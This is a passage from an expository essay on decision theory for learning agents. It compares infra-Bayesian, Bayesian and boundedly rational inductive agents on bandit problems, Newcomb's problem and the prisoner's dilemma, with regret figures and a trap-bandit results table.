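Another experiment shows why regret depends on the benchmark. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, perhaps in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, even if the first keeps doing better. Its infra-Bayesian regret is zero, because this guarantees an expected reward of 0.4 a round and no policy guarantees more. Compared with an agent that knows the true probabilities, however, it can lose up to 0.3 a round, while a Bayesian whose prior favours the first arm can lose up to 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform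 prior would also choose the second arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only over Bayesians whose priors wrongly favour the first.

The most informative test is the "trap bandit". One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent lets Murphy decide. These are the results for agents that always choose the action they currently rate highest, with regret measured against an agent that knows the true world:

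| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. The dangerous arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the safe arm's, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to pulling the dangerous arm once. In a safe world, a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times, each pull adding 0.4 to the regret.

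The infra-Bayesian agent thus avoids the harm of a badly wrong prior without having to choose a prior, but a Bayesian with the right prior does just as well in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. The Bayesian with a badly wrong prior still had a median regret of 595.2 when it explored by Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs and acts on it.

Despite its name, this bandit contains no trap in the sense that matters for learnability, because a catastrophe reduces the reward by 1,000 once and leaves later rounds unchanged. An agent with a million rounds left could pull the suspicious arm 500 times. In a risky world, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in those pulls is less than 1 per cent. The test would reduce the agent's total reward by at most about 4,800, or less than 0.005 per round.

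The infra-Bayesian agent does not run this test because Aryal and colleagues put the safe and risky worlds into one set. Murphy can then always choose the risky world, so testing the dangerous arm only lowers the guarantee. If the agent treated the two worlds as separate hypotheses with positive prior weights, the 2020 theorem would apply, and a sufficiently patient agent would learn which was true. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, so the average loss per round may not fall with experience.

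### Agents that test promises

Logical inductors have no comparable bounds. In the $10 version of Newcomb's problem, an LIDT agent that explores learns to take one box if Omega foresees its experiments, and both boxes if Omega does not. But the logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any finite set of days, so it implies no deadline for this learning and no limit on regret after any fixed number of rounds.

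Oesterheld and colleagues keep the idea of competing for influence but apply it to actions instead of beliefs. At each decision, their "boundedly rational inductive agent" chooses an option and estimates the reward. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the limit, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
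- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose Omega is right whenever the agent takes one box, including during tests. The hypothesis "take one box and receive $10" then holds in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least $10. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average income must also be at least $10, which requires taking one box in nearly every round. If Omega errs at random and is right with probability α, a similar theorem guarantees an average of at least 10α.

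This method also avoids the $5 and $10 problem, because it tests a hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 instead of cancelling the bet on it.

The result changes if Omega fails to foresee the tests. An agent that usually takes both boxes receives nothing when it tests taking one, so it can justifiably reject the hypothesis that taking one box pays. If it usually takes one box, it receives $11 when it tests taking both, as the hypothesis "take both and receive $11" predicts, and this leads it to stop taking one box. The agent therefore needs a predictor that foresees its tests, just as the LIDT agent needs one that foresees its experiments.

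Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. In their example, where rewards range from 0 to 1, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. The total allowance limits how far the agent can overestimate its rewards, so after 10,000 rounds the average overestimate is at most about 0.0016.

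A good hypothesis may nevertheless go untested for a long time. Suppose "take both and receive $1" is first on the list, and its only serious rival is "take one box and receive $10". On the 0-to-1 scale, the rival needs a wealth of 1/11 to win an auction. If it is tenth on the list, its allowance reaches this amount after about 5,000 rounds. It then wins, collects $10 for a bid of about $1, and has enough wealth to bid the full reward it promises from then on. If it is twentieth, reaching the first win takes more than 10¹⁵ rounds. The theorems guarantee success in the limit in both cases.

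### The case against requiring low regret

Oesterheld and colleagues considered and rejected low regret as the standard of rationality. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if an agent chooses the first option with probability p, that option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2 and the second gives p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, which rises from 0.25 when p is 0 to 0.75 when p is 1. Its regret is p²/4, which also rises with p, from 0 to 0.25, so an agent that minimised regret would also minimise its expected reward.

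If the second option instead pays the same as the first, every agent has zero regret, even though always choosing the first option is still best. The requirement then does not help the agent choose.

Sometimes a deterministic agent cannot achieve low regret. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Choosing the first option earns 0.5 when the second would supposedly have paid 1, and choosing the second earns nothing when the first would have paid 0.5, so the regret is 0.5 either way. An agent can avoid this by randomising in a way the environment cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a theory of rational choice should depend on access to such randomness. Their agent learns to take the certain 0.5.

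These arguments all concern what the agent would have earned from an unchosen option if the prediction had stayed the same, so they do not apply to infra-Bayesian regret. Under a hypothesis that describes the first example correctly, the policy with p = 1 has an infra-Bayesian regret of zero and the policy with p = 0 has a regret of 0.5. In the last example, the certain option has no regret, because a policy of choosing the other option earns nothing.

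The two theories also use similar hypotheses. To prove their bound for robust decision processes, Appel and Kosoy replace every model with a simpler one that recommends one action in each state, guarantees something about the result, and allows anything to happen after the other actions. This is close to the hypotheses of Oesterheld and colleagues, which combine a recommendation with a promise. Appel and Kosoy obtain a rate by restricting the class of models. Oesterheld and colleagues cover every hypothesis that an efficient program can compute, including ones about mathematics, but do not obtain a rate. They also conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors by adding pseudorandom choices.

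Their criterion allows very different outcomes when the predictor is another agent of the same kind. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, two such agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time. In the proof, one player tests the hypothesis "defect and receive 4" only in rounds when the other also defects. The test yields 1 instead of 4, so the hypothesis loses credibility. But this requires two agents designed to coordinate their tests. Other pairs that satisfy the same criterion can end up defecting almost all the time, and the theory guarantees each player only 1.
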